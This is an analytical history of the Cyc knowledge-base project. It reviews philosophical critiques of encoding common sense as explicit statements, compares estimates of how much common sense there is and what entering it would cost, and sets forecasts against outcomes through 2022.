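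The philosopher Jack Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, called Cyc the severest test so far of the idea that a machine's knowledge can consist of declarative statements. He was disappointed by how it handled substance, causality, inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem (how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything). Lenat, by contrast, considered the groundwork more or less complete by 1990 and wanted to spend only 20 percent of the project's effort on further thought about fundamentals. His approach is defensible as engineering, because a program can treat half a lump of peanut butter as peanut butter without a theory of substance. But it may fail in cases that fall between two partial theories, and a system meant to cope with novelty will meet many of those.

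### Meaning and situation

In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, his 1991 review of Lenat and Feigenbaum's case for Cyc, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith objected to the whole idea of storing common sense as explicit statements, because they miss how meaning depends on use and situation. A party guest who says "It's late" is giving a reason to go home, while someone who says it on a railway platform is complaining about the railway. A store of sentences leaves out the setting needed to tell these meanings apart.

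Lenat knew that the meaning of a sentence depends on the situation. In his example, the user of an air traffic simulation asks for the destination of Flight 803. The question may concern today's airplane, which has just been diverted to Chicago, or the scheduled daily route. The right answer may be a runway, an airport, a city or a country. Lenat proposed describing the situation explicitly. Cyc could even have a context for a single point in a conversation, in which "now" and "he" each have one meaning.

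This handles many cases, but something must still determine which context the system is in. If another statement does that, it may depend on the situation too, and so on. People avoid this regress because they are already in the situation. Someone who says "now" means the present moment without first looking up the time. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, made the related point that deduction works well within one small theory but ignores the situation in which someone makes the proof.

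A computer can be in a situation to some extent, since it has a clock, a user and a record of what the user has just typed. Smith's objection is therefore strong against the idea that a knowledge base understands anything by itself, but weaker against a knowledge base that is part of a system with other connections to its surroundings.

### Skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that everyday understanding was mostly knowing how to do things, and that no list of facts could replace it. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) uses the example of water. Young children know a great deal about water because they handle it. A theory containing everything they know would be massively complex, but they manage without one by learning thousands of typical cases and what to do in each.

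He and his brother Stuart described in more detail how adults learn a skill. A new driver follows rules about things anyone can identify, such as shifting into second gear at ten miles an hour. Later the driver learns to shift up when the engine sounds as if it is racing and down when it seems to be straining. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, the brothers write that words cannot adequately capture those sounds, so the learner needs a few good examples. With enough experience, the driver stops consulting rules. If this is right, an expert who has to state rules for a programmer goes back to working like a beginner, and the resulting program performs like a beginner or slightly better.

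Feigenbaum replied that people think hard about each step when they learn to tie their shoes, but afterwards the knowledge is "compiled", like a computer program, and no longer needs attention. On this view, experts still follow rules without noticing them. But Feigenbaum also reported that when he suggested rules to experts, they agreed, then added that anyone who had seen enough cases would know that the rule was not really true. He complained that knowledge was then in danger of becoming "ten thousand special cases".

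Interviews with experts cannot decide between these accounts, since experts would struggle to state their rules under either one. The success of programs does not decide between them either. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that computers could not rival the experts whose rules they used. In 1997, however, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue relied largely on searching through huge numbers of positions, so this shows that a machine can win without a grandmaster's skill, but not that grandmasters unconsciously follow rules.

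The objection applies to only part of common sense. Another of Lenat's examples, that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet, takes no practice and loses nothing when written down. By contrast, the rule "shift down when the engine strains" can be written down, but it is useless to a system that cannot recognize the sound of a straining engine. How much this matters depends on the job. A robot that pours water needs the skill of pouring, while a program that answers questions about spilled water may need only the facts.

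### Deduction

Drew McDermott's criticism was more damaging in one respect, because he had been a prominent supporter of the use of logic in AI. He criticized the proposal in Patrick Hayes's *Naive Physics Manifesto* (1978), which called for an all-out effort to write common sense in first-order logic. McDermott (1987) recounted in *A critique of pure reason* that Hayes hoped researchers could study much of the problem without being tied to particular computer programs.

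That hope depends on most everyday reasoning being deductive. If it is, logic determines which conclusions follow from a set of statements, and researchers can check the statements before anyone builds a program. But someone who works out how a soda cup came to be empty is not deducing the cause, because several causes could have emptied it. People also usually cannot prove that a plan will work. McDermott concluded that people cannot write down knowledge without considering how a program will use it. He also doubted that anyone could tell when most of it had been written down.

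In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy accepted that reasoning about the soda cup takes more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. He thought the same of planning, where a planner more or less proves that a plan succeeds within a simplified model and uses other kinds of reasoning to judge whether the model fits the world. He illustrated this mixture with the example of finding a building's height by dropping a barometer from it and timing the fall with a watch. The formula s = ½gt² gives about 44 meters for a fall of three seconds, but common sense has to choose the formula and decide what to time. McCarthy also conceded that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism.

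He placed his hopes in non-monotonic reasoning, although it had problems of its own. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, discussed an example by Vladimir Lifschitz that shows how defaults can conflict. Blocks A, B and C are on a table. Someone tries to put A on B, then B on C. A block normally moves when someone tries to move it, unless another block is on top. In symbols, with "odd" for some unexplained obstacle:

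- not odd(A) → A moves
- A moves → B does not move
- not odd(B) → B moves

A program that assumes as few oddities as possible finds two equally good outcomes: either A moves and blocks B, or A stays put for no reason and B moves. People accept only the first, but the rules do not favor it, since "if A moves, B does not" is logically equivalent to "if B moves, A does not". Giving earlier events priority works here, but McCarthy did not trust it in general, because people also reason from the present back to the past. He wanted to express that there is no known reason for A to fail, whereas A's success is a reason for B to fail. By October 1986 his group had two new formalisms that solved McDermott's similar puzzle about the shooting of a man called Fred. McCarthy admitted that McDermott might find another puzzle that would take years to solve.

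Others thought McDermott had been too gentle. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has good reasons to stop believing in Santa Claus and hopes that someone will refute them. McCarthy answered such critics that logic was "the only game in town". He bet that anyone who devised another formalism able to express and communicate general common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

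Cyc was less exposed to this criticism than Hayes's proposal. Its engine weighed arguments, so Lenat did not need most reasoning to be deductive. He also designed the language partly in response to its use. In a 1993 passage that Hanson and Yudkowsky quote, Guha and Lenat said they changed the code when it could not readily handle some assertion or behavior. But they also described Cyc as a shared resource for many programs. Its staff were therefore writing knowledge for uses they could not yet test, and McDermott's question of how they would know when they had enough still applied.

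### Replacing the names

Yudkowsky criticized Cyc's English names and proposed testing a system by replacing every name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. He thought Deep Blue would pass because it would play exactly as well as before. He thought Cyc might still be able to count or check simple sets of axioms for consistency, but he considered the rest "bogus".

In this example of the test, the left column contains two facts about collections, one fact about Alice, and the rule that connects them. The right column contains the same statements with arbitrary symbols in place of the names.

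| With English names | With arbitrary symbols |
|---|---|
| (genls Surgeon Doctor) | (g1 g2 g3) |
| (genls Doctor Person) | (g1 g3 g4) |
| (isa Alice Surgeon) | (g5 g6 g2) |
| If (isa x y) and (genls y z), then (isa x z) | If (g5 x y) and (g1 y z), then (g5 x z) |

On the left, the engine derives that Alice is a doctor and then that she is a person. On the right, it follows the same steps to derive (g5 g6 g3) and then (g5 g6 g4). The engine never used the spelling of the names, so in this sense Cyc passes just as Deep Blue does.

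Nothing in the four lines on the right connects them to surgeons any more. They would all still be true if g2 stood for oaks, g3 for trees, g4 for plants and g6 for a particular oak. This hardly matters for Deep Blue, because the rules of chess define everything the program has to deal with, but surgeons exist outside the program.

A defender of Cyc can answer that four lines are too few. Adding that every g3 treats sick g4s rules out the interpretation with oaks, since trees do not treat sick plants. Each further assertion excludes more interpretations, and enough relations between the terms might leave only the intended one.

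The web of assertions narrows the possible interpretations, but logic alone cannot reduce them to one. If an interpretation makes all the assertions true, one can swap its objects for one another and change the meaning of every relation to match, and the assertions will remain true, however many there are. Most of these alternatives are absurdly contrived, and a defender may fairly ignore them for practical purposes. Still, relations among symbols fix at most a pattern, and something else has to connect that pattern to actual surgeons. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks made a broader objection to the logic-based tradition, including McDermott's own work. Fetzer (1991), in *Epistemology and Cognition*, summarized the objection as being that the tradition rests on the mistaken belief that networks of inferential relations might be sufficient.

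Hanson responded to the test by arguing that conversation is a kind of action. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random symbol, you could not converse either, though you would not have lost your knowledge. He was right that this version of the test is unfair, because it changes the system's internal names and also cuts its connections to the outside world. If only the internal names are changed, the system behaves as before.

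Even modest connections between Cyc's terms and outside data can be useful. Lenat described a working prototype that checked databases for violations of common sense, such as an employee hired before birth. Once someone links Cyc's terms to the columns for birth dates and hiring dates, the system can find errors in records about real people, whatever its internal symbols look like. This is more than Yudkowsky conceded such a system could do, although comparing two dates requires little knowledge of birth.

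The test is more useful as a warning to builders. McCarthy thought English words were fine as reminders, and that a technical term need not have all the associations of the ordinary word, as long as nobody brought those associations back in later without changing the axioms. A person reading `Surgeon` thinks of scalpels and hospitals, but the program contains only what someone has entered about the term.

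### Stating knowledge and finding it

Critics of Cyc often failed to distinguish knowledge that may be impossible to state, such as how a straining engine sounds, from knowledge that is easy to state but that the system does not find or apply in time.

A story that Dreyfus took from the AI researcher Eugene Charniak illustrates the difference. It is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to buy presents. Janet decides to buy a kite, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. Grammatically, "it" seems to refer to the kite Jack already has, but any four-year-old knows that it refers to the new one.

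The missing knowledge is roughly that people do not want a second thing of the same kind. Dreyfus asked where a program would store this, since it is not specifically about birthdays, gifts or household objects. The rule is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles. But people can state all of this, as Dreyfus did. The hard part is thinking of the rule when Penny speaks and seeing that it applies to kites but not to cookies.

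A simple way to tell the failures apart is to repeat a question the system got wrong and supply the relevant statement with it. If the system then answers correctly, the knowledge could be stated, and the system either lacked it or failed to find it. A search of the knowledge base shows which. If no statement that anyone can write helps, the reasoning may be at fault, or the knowledge may be of the kind that Dreyfus argued cannot be written down as statements.

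Finding the right statement gets harder as the store grows. Suppose the engine combines statements two at a time. A million statements give about a trillion ordered pairs, and a machine that tried a million pairs a second would need more than eleven days for a single step of inference. Real systems use indexes to skip most of the pairs, and dividing the statements into contexts also reduces the number to try. If 500 contexts held 2,000 statements each, trying all the pairs within one context would take four seconds. But the system would then have to choose the right context, and one may not be enough, since the kite story draws on birthdays, shopping and ownership.

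Speed is only part of the difficulty, since most conclusions that follow from a set of beliefs are not worth drawing. Doyle (1987) argued in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* that which ones are worth drawing depends not only on the reasoner's beliefs but also on what it wants and what it expects to gain from an inference, so two agents with the same beliefs may be "competent or comatose". Doyle still saw a point in writing knowledge down before programming. He thought researchers should specify preferences and plans as well as facts, and that a program could then build some of these into its procedures without storing them as explicit statements. This is a better answer to McDermott than adding more facts, but it makes the task larger than the one Lenat described, and part of the added work is designing the architecture.

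Guha and Lenat hoped that if Cyc failed, the failure might at least indicate whether the symbolic approach was flawed. Copeland was less hopeful. He thought the project might fail because the task was too difficult, which would leave its basic assumptions untested.

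## How much common sense there is, and how long entering it would take

Lenat's third premise was that people could enter enough common sense at an affordable cost. This depends mainly on how much of it there is, and estimates ranged from a hundred thousand items to a billion. Ten people could enter a hundred thousand items in about a year, but a billion would take them thousands of years. Nobody had counted the items directly. Most estimates came from multiplying the number of something countable, such as the articles in an encyclopedia, by a guessed number.

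### Estimates in binary digits

In an early calculation of this kind, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how large a program would have to be to do well in the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favored the lower values and thought that most of the capacity held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind opponent. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits.

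Turing made an informed guess that a whole program, including its methods of reasoning, would be 10^9 digits long. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that speed the job would take a million working days. He estimated that about sixty people could finish it in fifty years if they threw nothing away, but each would have to work about 333 days a year. At 250 days a year, they would need 67 years. Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and suggested programming a child's mind and educating it.

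Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used a different method to estimate about 10^9 bits. He used measurements of how fast people store information in long-term memory and forget it, and also analyzed how much information people need for tasks that depend on memory.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments behind the estimate. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often true-or-false or multiple-choice because these formats can detect even a vague memory. In many of the experiments, other people took the same test without having seen the material, and the difference in scores showed how much the first group remembered. Dividing the amount remembered by the time spent on the material gave nearly two bits per second for every kind of material. A seventy-year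 life contains about 1.5 billion waking seconds, so someone who forgot nothing would store about 3 × 10^9 bits at this rate. Merkle thought the estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Landauer's estimate has better evidence behind it than the others, but it measures what an adult remembers rather than common sense. That includes friends' faces, songs and the layout of their home, which nobody proposed entering into Cyc. It excludes whatever people are born knowing and, as Merkle pointed out, skills such as riding a bicycle. The agreement between Turing and Landauer therefore means little, since Turing estimated the size of a program and Landauer estimated the contents of a person's memory.

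### Estimates of about a million items

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, gave an often-quoted estimate in his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a collection of early work in the field that he edited. He wrote that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited readers who disagreed to multiply the figures by ten, so he evidently did not consider them precise.

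Lenat and Feigenbaum cited three calculations that each gave roughly a million frames:

- The Cyc project multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames per article, which makes 900,000.
- EDR, a Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary, counted 200,000 words with one frame for each of a few languages. Five languages would make a million.
- Minsky assumed that people form four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over about 200,000 hours, this makes 800,000.

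Lenat and Feigenbaum called these estimates independent, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Each calculation includes a number that nobody had measured well, such as the 30 frames or the four memories. The 200,000 hours also include sleep, and counting only sixteen waking hours a day would reduce Minsky's total to about 533,000. The three calculations also count different things. A dictionary may need a frame for "dog" in each language, although the common sense about dogs is largely the same. Much of what people learn while growing up, they said, concerns their own home, family and friends, so many of Minsky's memories would not be common sense.

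From these figures they concluded that a useful knowledge base would take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade. That is an average of 20 people, each entering 5,000 frames a year, or about 20 frames per working day. Each frame would cost $50 and each person-year $250,000, which presumably covered computers and other expenses as well as salaries.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd estimated in 1985 that the labor would take 150 person-years. They assumed that a person could encode one paragraph a day, and most of the 30,000 articles in a one-volume encyclopedia are a paragraph long. Their total implies 200 working days a year. The *Britannica* had nine times as many articles, about five times as long on average, so encoding it at the same speed would take 6,750 person-years.

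Accounts of Cyc's origins attribute a much higher estimate, 1,000 to 3,000 person-years, to a 1983 meeting at Stanford. That would take twenty people 50 to 150 years. Without a derivation, it is unclear whether the people at the meeting thought there was more knowledge to enter than Lenat and Feigenbaum did, or thought entering it would go more slowly.

The 1985 plan also distinguished the facts in an encyclopedia from the common sense needed to understand them. The staff found about a dozen unstated assumptions in a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel. For instance, half a piece of coke is still coke, and the products of an industrial process are usually worth more than what goes into it. In the fall of 1985 the average article still required dozens of new common sense frames. The team guessed that the number would drop to 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles, because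 later ones would rely on the same assumptions.

If the first 3,000 articles needed 30 new frames each and the other 27,000 needed 0.1 each, common sense would take only 92,700 frames. Most of the 900,000 frames in the encyclopedia calculation would then be facts stated in the articles, which a program could collect once it could read. But if the average stayed at 30, common sense alone would take 900,000 frames. The amount of hand entry therefore depended heavily on how fast the number of new common-sense frames needed per article fell, which the project could measure as it went.

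### Whether part of it would be enough

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the system would need only 20 to 50 percent of common sense. They reasoned that people stop trying to communicate with a listener who repeatedly fails to recognize what they mention. Similarly, the system might need to know 30 percent of all the situations people use in analogies to have a 30 percent chance of knowing the one someone chooses. This assumes that useful analogies are spread evenly over everything people know. They admitted this might be false, and wanted to build the knowledge base to find out.

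Their argument works better for finding analogies than for reading. Suppose the system contains 30 percent of the relevant concepts, scattered at random. If any one of ten analogies would solve a problem, the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. But if a sentence requires five particular concepts, the chance that it has all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.2 percent. Even with 50 percent coverage, this chance is only about 3 percent. The staff could do much better by entering the most common concepts first. Still, a store large enough to supply useful analogies may be far too small for the next stage of the plan, in which the system learns from text.

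### Larger estimates

By 1989 Lenat was expecting a much bigger job, with "tens of millions" of facts, rules of thumb, stories and other items that everybody knows. Cyc had about half a million entries, and he expected about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. The second increase meant adding about 10 million entries a year, which would require 2,000 people at the 5,000 a year per person implied by the 1987 estimate. Lenat must have expected much faster entry, with a lot of help from Cyc itself, or been counting smaller units than before.

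Minsky's estimates grew too. In an article for *Communications of the ACM*, he suggested that perhaps a thousand of our most common words each have links to thousands of other concepts, so that knowledge of language alone amounts to millions of units. In *Common Sense*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) guessed that a typical person knows perhaps a million things in each important area of life. He found it easy to think of a dozen such areas but hard to think of a hundred, so he concluded that a machine with humanlike reasoning might need only "a few dozen millions" of items.

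His figures for social knowledge show how rough this was. He supposed that we may know thousands of facts about each of the tens of people closest to us, hundreds about each person in a wider circle of hundreds, and tens about each of up to a thousand people. If that means 1,000 facts about each of 10 people, 100 about each of 100, and 10 about each of 1,000, the total is 30,000. If it means 5,000 about each of 50 people, 500 about each of 500, and 50 about each of 1,000, the total is 550,000. Much of this knowledge is also about one's own acquaintances, so a stranger would not share it.

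Lenat's figure of a billion things for a six-year-old is hard to reconcile with any of these estimates. A child would have to learn more than five things every second, day and night, to reach a billion by the age of six. At Minsky's rate of four an hour, the child would have learned about 210,000. Lenat did not explain how he arrived at a billion, but the figure makes more sense if it includes things a child has never thought about but could work out when asked, such as that a particular shoe will not fit inside a particular cup. In that case, it is a poor guide to how much anyone would have to type.

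### Bits, frames, assertions and inferences

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Turing | At most about 10^9 | Binary digits of a program |
| Landauer | About 10^9 | Bits that an adult remembers |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum | Under 1 million | Frames |
| Minsky's later estimate | A few dozen million | Items of knowledge |
| Lenat (1989), for entry | Tens of millions | Facts, rules, stories and other items |
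| Lenat (1989), for a six-year-old | About 1 billion | Things known |

The units in this table are too different to compare directly. A frame usually contains several assertions. Cyc's first frame for coke recorded what kind of thing it was, its color, ingredients, hardness and porosity, the process that uses it and the process that produces it. These are seven assertions, so a million frames like this would contain 7 million.

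The number of assertions also depends on how well the staff organize them. The staff first described irrigation in its own frame, then moved almost all of the description to a general frame for transporting things, which the frames for rain and evaporation could also use. Such changes can make a knowledge base smaller without removing any knowledge, as when the staff replaced many statements about pairs of occupations with one rule. Two knowledge bases could therefore contain the same knowledge but very different numbers of assertions.

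A computer needs about 20 bits to identify one term out of a million, so a simple assertion made of three terms takes about 60 bits. If people store knowledge in a similar way, Landauer's 10^9 bits would hold nearly 17 million assertions, fairly close to the "tens of millions" that Lenat expected to enter. But nobody knows whether they do, so the similarity may be accidental.

Estimates of how much common sense there is are largest when they count everything a system can infer. For example, the single assertion that people can see the nose of anyone they are facing can yield up to 999,000 conclusions about a thousand people, one for each ordered pair. Nobody has to enter these conclusions, so an estimate of labor should count only the assertions people must supply. Estimates of what a person knows often don't separate those assertions from the conclusions that follow from them.

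### From an amount to a number of years

If N is the number of assertions to enter, r the number one person enters in a year, and w the number of workers, the time in years is

T = N/(r × w).

For the examples below, r is 10,000. In a year of 250 eight-hour days, this means 40 assertions a day, or one every twelve minutes, including the time to decide what to write and to check it. The costs use the $250,000 per person-year implied by Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate, not adjusted for inflation.

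| Assertions | Person-years | Workers | Years | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 100 | 20 | 5 | $25 million |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 20 | 500 | $2.5 billion |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 50 | 2,000 | $25 billion |

If there are only a million assertions to enter, the job is smaller than the one Lenat and Feigenbaum planned for, and Lenat's third premise is clearly true. Entering 100 million in ten years would take 1,000 people. A government could pay for that, but it would be a very different project from one with a few dozen researchers. Entering a billion in the same time would take 10,000 people.

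The choice of r matters less than the choice of N, because plausible values of r differ by perhaps a factor of ten, whereas the estimates of N differ by a factor of a thousand or more. At seven assertions per frame, Lenat and Feigenbaum's 5,000 frames a year would be 35,000 assertions, and twenty people each working at that speed would still need about 143 years to enter 100 million.

### Adding workers

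The formula assumes that doubling the staff halves the time. Much of the work can be done in parallel, since one person can write about cooking while another writes about banks, but they have to use shared terms in the same way. Lenat described how a knowledge base could diverge if one person used another's terms with a slightly different meaning, or entered the same knowledge again under another name. Some earlier projects kept the terms consistent by having all the experts discuss their entries with one person, who was responsible for the whole knowledge base, but this does not work for a staff of a thousand.

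A made-up example shows how much coordination could matter. Suppose each worker loses 0.1 percent of their time for every colleague. With 20 workers, the loss is about 2 percent. With 500, half of everyone's time goes to coordination, so the team does the work of about 250 people. Adding more people reduces total output, and at 1,000 almost nothing gets done. At best, with 500 workers, this project would take 40 years to enter 100 million assertions and 400 years to enter a billion.

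A real project would not lose time so regularly, and it could divide people into teams that rarely need to talk to each other. Cyc's contexts would help, because rules about weddings can assume things that rules about camping do not. But every team would still depend on the general terms for time, place and cause, so a change to one could affect them all.

In their 1985 plan, Lenat and his colleagues wanted to test their language and tools on every type of article before hiring a large staff who had little training. They wrote that continued failure to use such a staff well could be fatal to the project. Their alternatives were to spread the work over other research groups, or to build an interface with which a small team could enter knowledge ten or twenty times faster.

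### Reusing earlier entries

Reuse was the main reason to expect such a speedup. Someone adding tigers can copy the frame for lions and change what differs, which is faster than starting from nothing and keeps the slots' meanings consistent. Lenat and his colleagues estimated that an encyclopedia contains only about 400 types of article, and they expected a new article to be relatively easy to add once the system had one of the same type. They also hoped that Cyc would suggest what to copy and make some of the changes itself, such as turning a rule about weapons and enemy soldiers into one about drugs and bacteria.

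Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the time needed to find the right frame might grow with the logarithm of the number of entries in the store. If so, it would only double between a thousand entries and a million, and would grow by half with another thousandfold increase. The time saved by reusing frames could easily outweigh this growth.

Copying also spreads mistakes. Someone who copies the frame for lions to make one for tigers has to notice that tigers, unlike lions, mostly live alone. So a person still has to read each new entry, which limits how fast the work can go. For 50 people to enter 100 million assertions in ten years, each would have to approve 800 a day, or one every 36 seconds. This might be possible if most of the assertions were correct and simple. For a billion, each person would have to approve one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can check assertions properly at that speed, so most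 of the knowledge would have to come from an unsupervised program instead of hand entry.

### Rare facts

Some common sense facts are far more useful than others. Lenat and his colleagues expected the first few thousand to be the most important and later ones to explain exceptions. If they were right, a project could become useful long before it was complete.

Suppose there are 100 million assertions in all, and people need the second most common assertion half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, but nobody has shown that common sense does. The most common million assertions would then account for about 76 percent of all uses, and twenty people could enter them in five years. Covering 95 percent of uses would require about 39 million assertions, which would take the same twenty people about 193 years to enter.

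How useful the first million assertions would be depends on the task. If a question needs one assertion, the system has it about three-quarters of the time. If understanding a passage takes five, and having one does not make having the others more likely, the system has all five about 25 percent of the time. A product that can return "I don't know" might still sell, but a program meant to learn by reading would often misinterpret the text.

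It is also unclear where common sense ends. Lenat and his colleagues discussed a two-sentence story in which Napoleon dies on St. Helena and Wellington is saddened. A reader knows that Wellington must have heard the news, and one rule about famous people hearing of each other's lives is enough to explain this. When the staff asked why the rule held, they needed further assertions about witnesses, people passing on news, curiosity and the wish to seem important. The builders can always ask for another reason, so the total number of assertions depends on where they decide to stop.

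Lenat's plan required only enough knowledge to reach the crossover point, so the N in the formula should be that amount, which could be much smaller than the whole of common sense. None of the estimates measured this amount, since nobody had built a system that had reached the crossover point. The best early evidence would have been the number of new common sense frames required per article. The 1985 team wrote that if this number did not fall, they might have to reorganize the knowledge to stop it "from continuing to explode in size".

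## What forty years of hand entry produced

By 2022 Cyc's knowledge base contained about 30 million assertions. Building it had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, according to *Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu's critical history of the project, or ten times the labor and four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned for in 1987. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, earned enough from the result to stay in business. But Cyc never began to learn mainly by itself, which was the purpose of entering so much knowledge by hand.

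### How the staff worked

Under the 1985 plan, a small group of researchers would first slowly encode one encyclopedia article from each of the 400 or so types. Then 10 to 50 people with little training would add the other 99 percent of the articles, mostly by copying and editing.

For each of the first articles, the researchers started with what the sentences stated. Even this could be difficult. An article on grebes, a kind of water bird, mentions that they have small wings, and Lenat and his colleagues found six possible meanings. For example, the wings might be short compared with those of other water birds, or short for the size of the grebe's body. The intended meaning was that the ratio of wing to body is smaller in grebes than in typical water birds. The researchers gave each of the six meanings its own kind of slot, so that they could specify the right one in later entries.

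Next they moved each fact to the most general concept it was true of, as they did with irrigation. They looked for facts that recurred in different frames, and for facts that could be stated in one short English sentence but needed a long formal entry. The frame for coke included the fact that coke contains traces of various other elements. This is probably true of most mixtures, so it could become a default for mixtures.

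The researchers then wrote down what the author had assumed the reader knew, and put these new facts through the same steps. Much of this knowledge concerned economics and human motives. They also looked for knowledge that connects one sentence to the next, but most short articles needed almost none because their sentences could come in any order. Historical articles needed more. For example, a reader who learns that atomic bombs fell on two Japanese cities and that Japan then surrendered has to supply the motive for surrendering. To fill such gaps, the team entered a tree of human goals, with survival and emotional well-being near the top and curiosity, friendship and revenge further down.

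Finally, they wrote questions that someone who had read the article should be able to answer. If Cyc got one wrong, they added the missing fact or method of reasoning, and they occasionally checked that Cyc could still answer the questions about earlier articles. This is a good way to find gaps but a weak test of understanding, because the same people chose the article, encoded it and wrote the questions.

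Copying existing entries was supposed to make later ones much quicker to write. Someone adding patients could start from the entry for students, which already said that students are people who receive a service. They would then only have to add that the service is medical care and that a typical patient has something wrong with their health.

Lenat and his colleagues illustrated the purpose of this work with an example from medicine. A medical program has the rule that if a doctor asks a patient about a symptom and the patient says yes, then the patient has the symptom. The person entering the rule tells Cyc that asking in an interview is a kind of query. Cyc's general entries about communication and memory already include the conditions that people must understand each other, want to communicate and remember accurately. By negating these conditions, Cyc can work out that the rule might fail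 if the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to give the true answer, or misremembered. Nobody has to think of these exceptions separately for medicine, and the same entries would work for a police interview.

The staff soon dropped the encyclopedia plan. According to Liu, they came to see the unprinted assumptions as their real task, a change Lenat called going from the black to the white. Around 1990 they rewrote much of the system in the richer formal language, so they had to enter a lot of knowledge again.

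### Forecasts and outcomes

In 1989 Lenat jokingly named September 1, 1994, as the day machines would learn. Two years later he put the break-even point at about 10 million facts. A larger knowledge base was also supposed to prevent mistakes such as Cyc's inference that everyone in the world was Lenat's friend, which was true of everyone in the knowledge base.

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
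|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Most of a one-volume encyclopedia encoded in about ten years | The staff turned to unstated knowledge instead |
| 1989 | 5 million entries by mid-1990 | About 1 million axioms in 1995 |
| 1989 | 50 million entries by the end of 1994 | About 30 million assertions in 2022 |
| 1989 | Learning overtakes hand entry around the end of 1994 | Did not happen |
| 2001 | Volunteers add 10 million assertions in 2002 | 2.2 to 3.2 million assertions in all in the mid-2000s |
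| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million in 2022 |

The units differ somewhat, since an "entry" in 1989 may not correspond to one "axiom" in 1995. The total also varied by source, as another description of Cyc from about 1995 counted only some 400,000 "significant" assertions. Lenat argued in 1995 that the exact number hardly mattered, since good organization can shrink a knowledge base. But the forecasts were off by factors of five to fifty, and better organization can explain only part of this.

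The forecasts of 2001 relied on the internet. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base for free as OpenCyc, and Lenat hoped that thousands or even millions of volunteers would teach the system. In 2005 the company put a game online in which players judged whether statements were true, false or meaningless. Some people played it for many hours a month, but Liu found no figure for how much knowledge it produced. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people had confused the fragment with Cyc itself.

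Lenat sounded much more confident when he gave dates than when he estimated his odds. A biographical chapter, *DOUG LENAT*, begins with his remark that few people get a "2-10% chance" of dramatically changing how the world works, and that those who do should take it. At such odds, one failure does not show that the attempt was unreasonable, but it does count against the schedule, which he extended each time a date passed.

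### What an assertion cost

The totals for 1995 and 2022 give a rough measure of whether the work became faster as the store grew.

| Period | Person-years | Assertions added | Assertions per person-year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1984–1995 | 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1995–2022 | 1,900 | 29 million | About 15,300 |

The knowledge base grew about twelve times as fast in the second period as in the first, but the project used nearly eight times as much labor per year, about 70 person-years instead of 9. Output per person therefore rose by only about half. If Cyc had passed the crossover point, output per person should have risen far more, because the system would have been adding more knowledge than its staff did.

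The comparison somewhat understates the output of the people entering knowledge, since the later person-years include programmers and work for customers. If all of the earlier labor but only a quarter of the later labor went into entering knowledge, output per person would have risen about sixfold. That would be a respectable improvement for an office over three decades, but far short of what would be expected from a system that acquires knowledge on its own.

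At $200 million for 30 million assertions, each assertion cost about $6.70. Liu estimates about $5 per assertion from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. These figures are rough, since 30 million assertions at $5 each would have cost only $150 million. The later drop might mean that Cyc had at last begun to help substantially. Liu also suggests a more ordinary explanation, that most of the new assertions served particular customers and that business rules already written down are easier to formalize than common sense.

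It is harder to say how many of the 30 million assertions people wrote by hand. In 1995 Lenat reported about a million handcrafted axioms and counted separately the "millions more" that Cyc had inferred and stored. Later totals are not broken down this way. Lenat also estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes, including working out its content and testing it. At that rate, one person could write 1,500 rules in a year of 250 eight-hour days. Even if all 2,000 person-years had gone into writing rules, they would have produced 3 million, or a tenth of the total.

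The first million assertions alone would have taken 667 person-years at that speed, but Lenat reported 100. Most assertions must therefore have been much easier to produce than a carefully tested rule. Many were probably simple facts or edited copies, and others may have come from databases and programs. A cautious estimate is that people wrote at least a million assertions by hand, but no more than about 3 million with the care Lenat described.

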